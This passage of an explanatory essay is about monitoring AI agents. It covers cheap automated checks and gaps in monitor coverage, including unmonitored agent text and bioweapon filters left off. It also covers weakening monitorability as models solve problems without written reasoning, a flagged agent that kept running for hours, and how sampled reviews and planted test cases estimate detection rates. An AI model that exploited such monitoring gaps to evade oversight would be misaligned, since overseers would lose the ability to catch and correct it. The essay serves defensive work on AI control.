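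No agency could examine every traveller or tax return in such detail. The search also covered past behaviour, like the audits of earlier tax years that worked well in the laboratory, so an agent couldn't escape it by behaving well afterwards. Where checks take this little effort, an operator can give every model the same automated check and ration only the human reviews.

Even checks that take little effort to run miss whatever nobody connects to them. Only about half of the text that Anthropic's agents process passes through its main monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem because they visited only declared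 buildings.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AI models now commonly review other models' actions. Researchers also study how a more trusted model could screen a less trusted one. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, reviewers often rely on a model's written reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra can write none and still solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

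Fast detection also doesn't guarantee a fast response. In one case Rein mentions, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Human reviewers are still needed to find out what the automated checks miss. Suppose a company can review 50 runs a week and reserves five of those reviews for random runs that the monitor hasn't flagged. Even if all 260 runs reviewed this way in a year were clean, more than 1% of unflagged runs could still contain misbehaviour, which might be thousands of runs. The company could learn more by testing the monitor on known examples. If it planted 100 examples of misbehaviour and the monitor caught 90, it would have a fair estimate of the detection probability, though only for the kinds of misbehaviour its testers had thought of. In early 2026 a METR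 employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.
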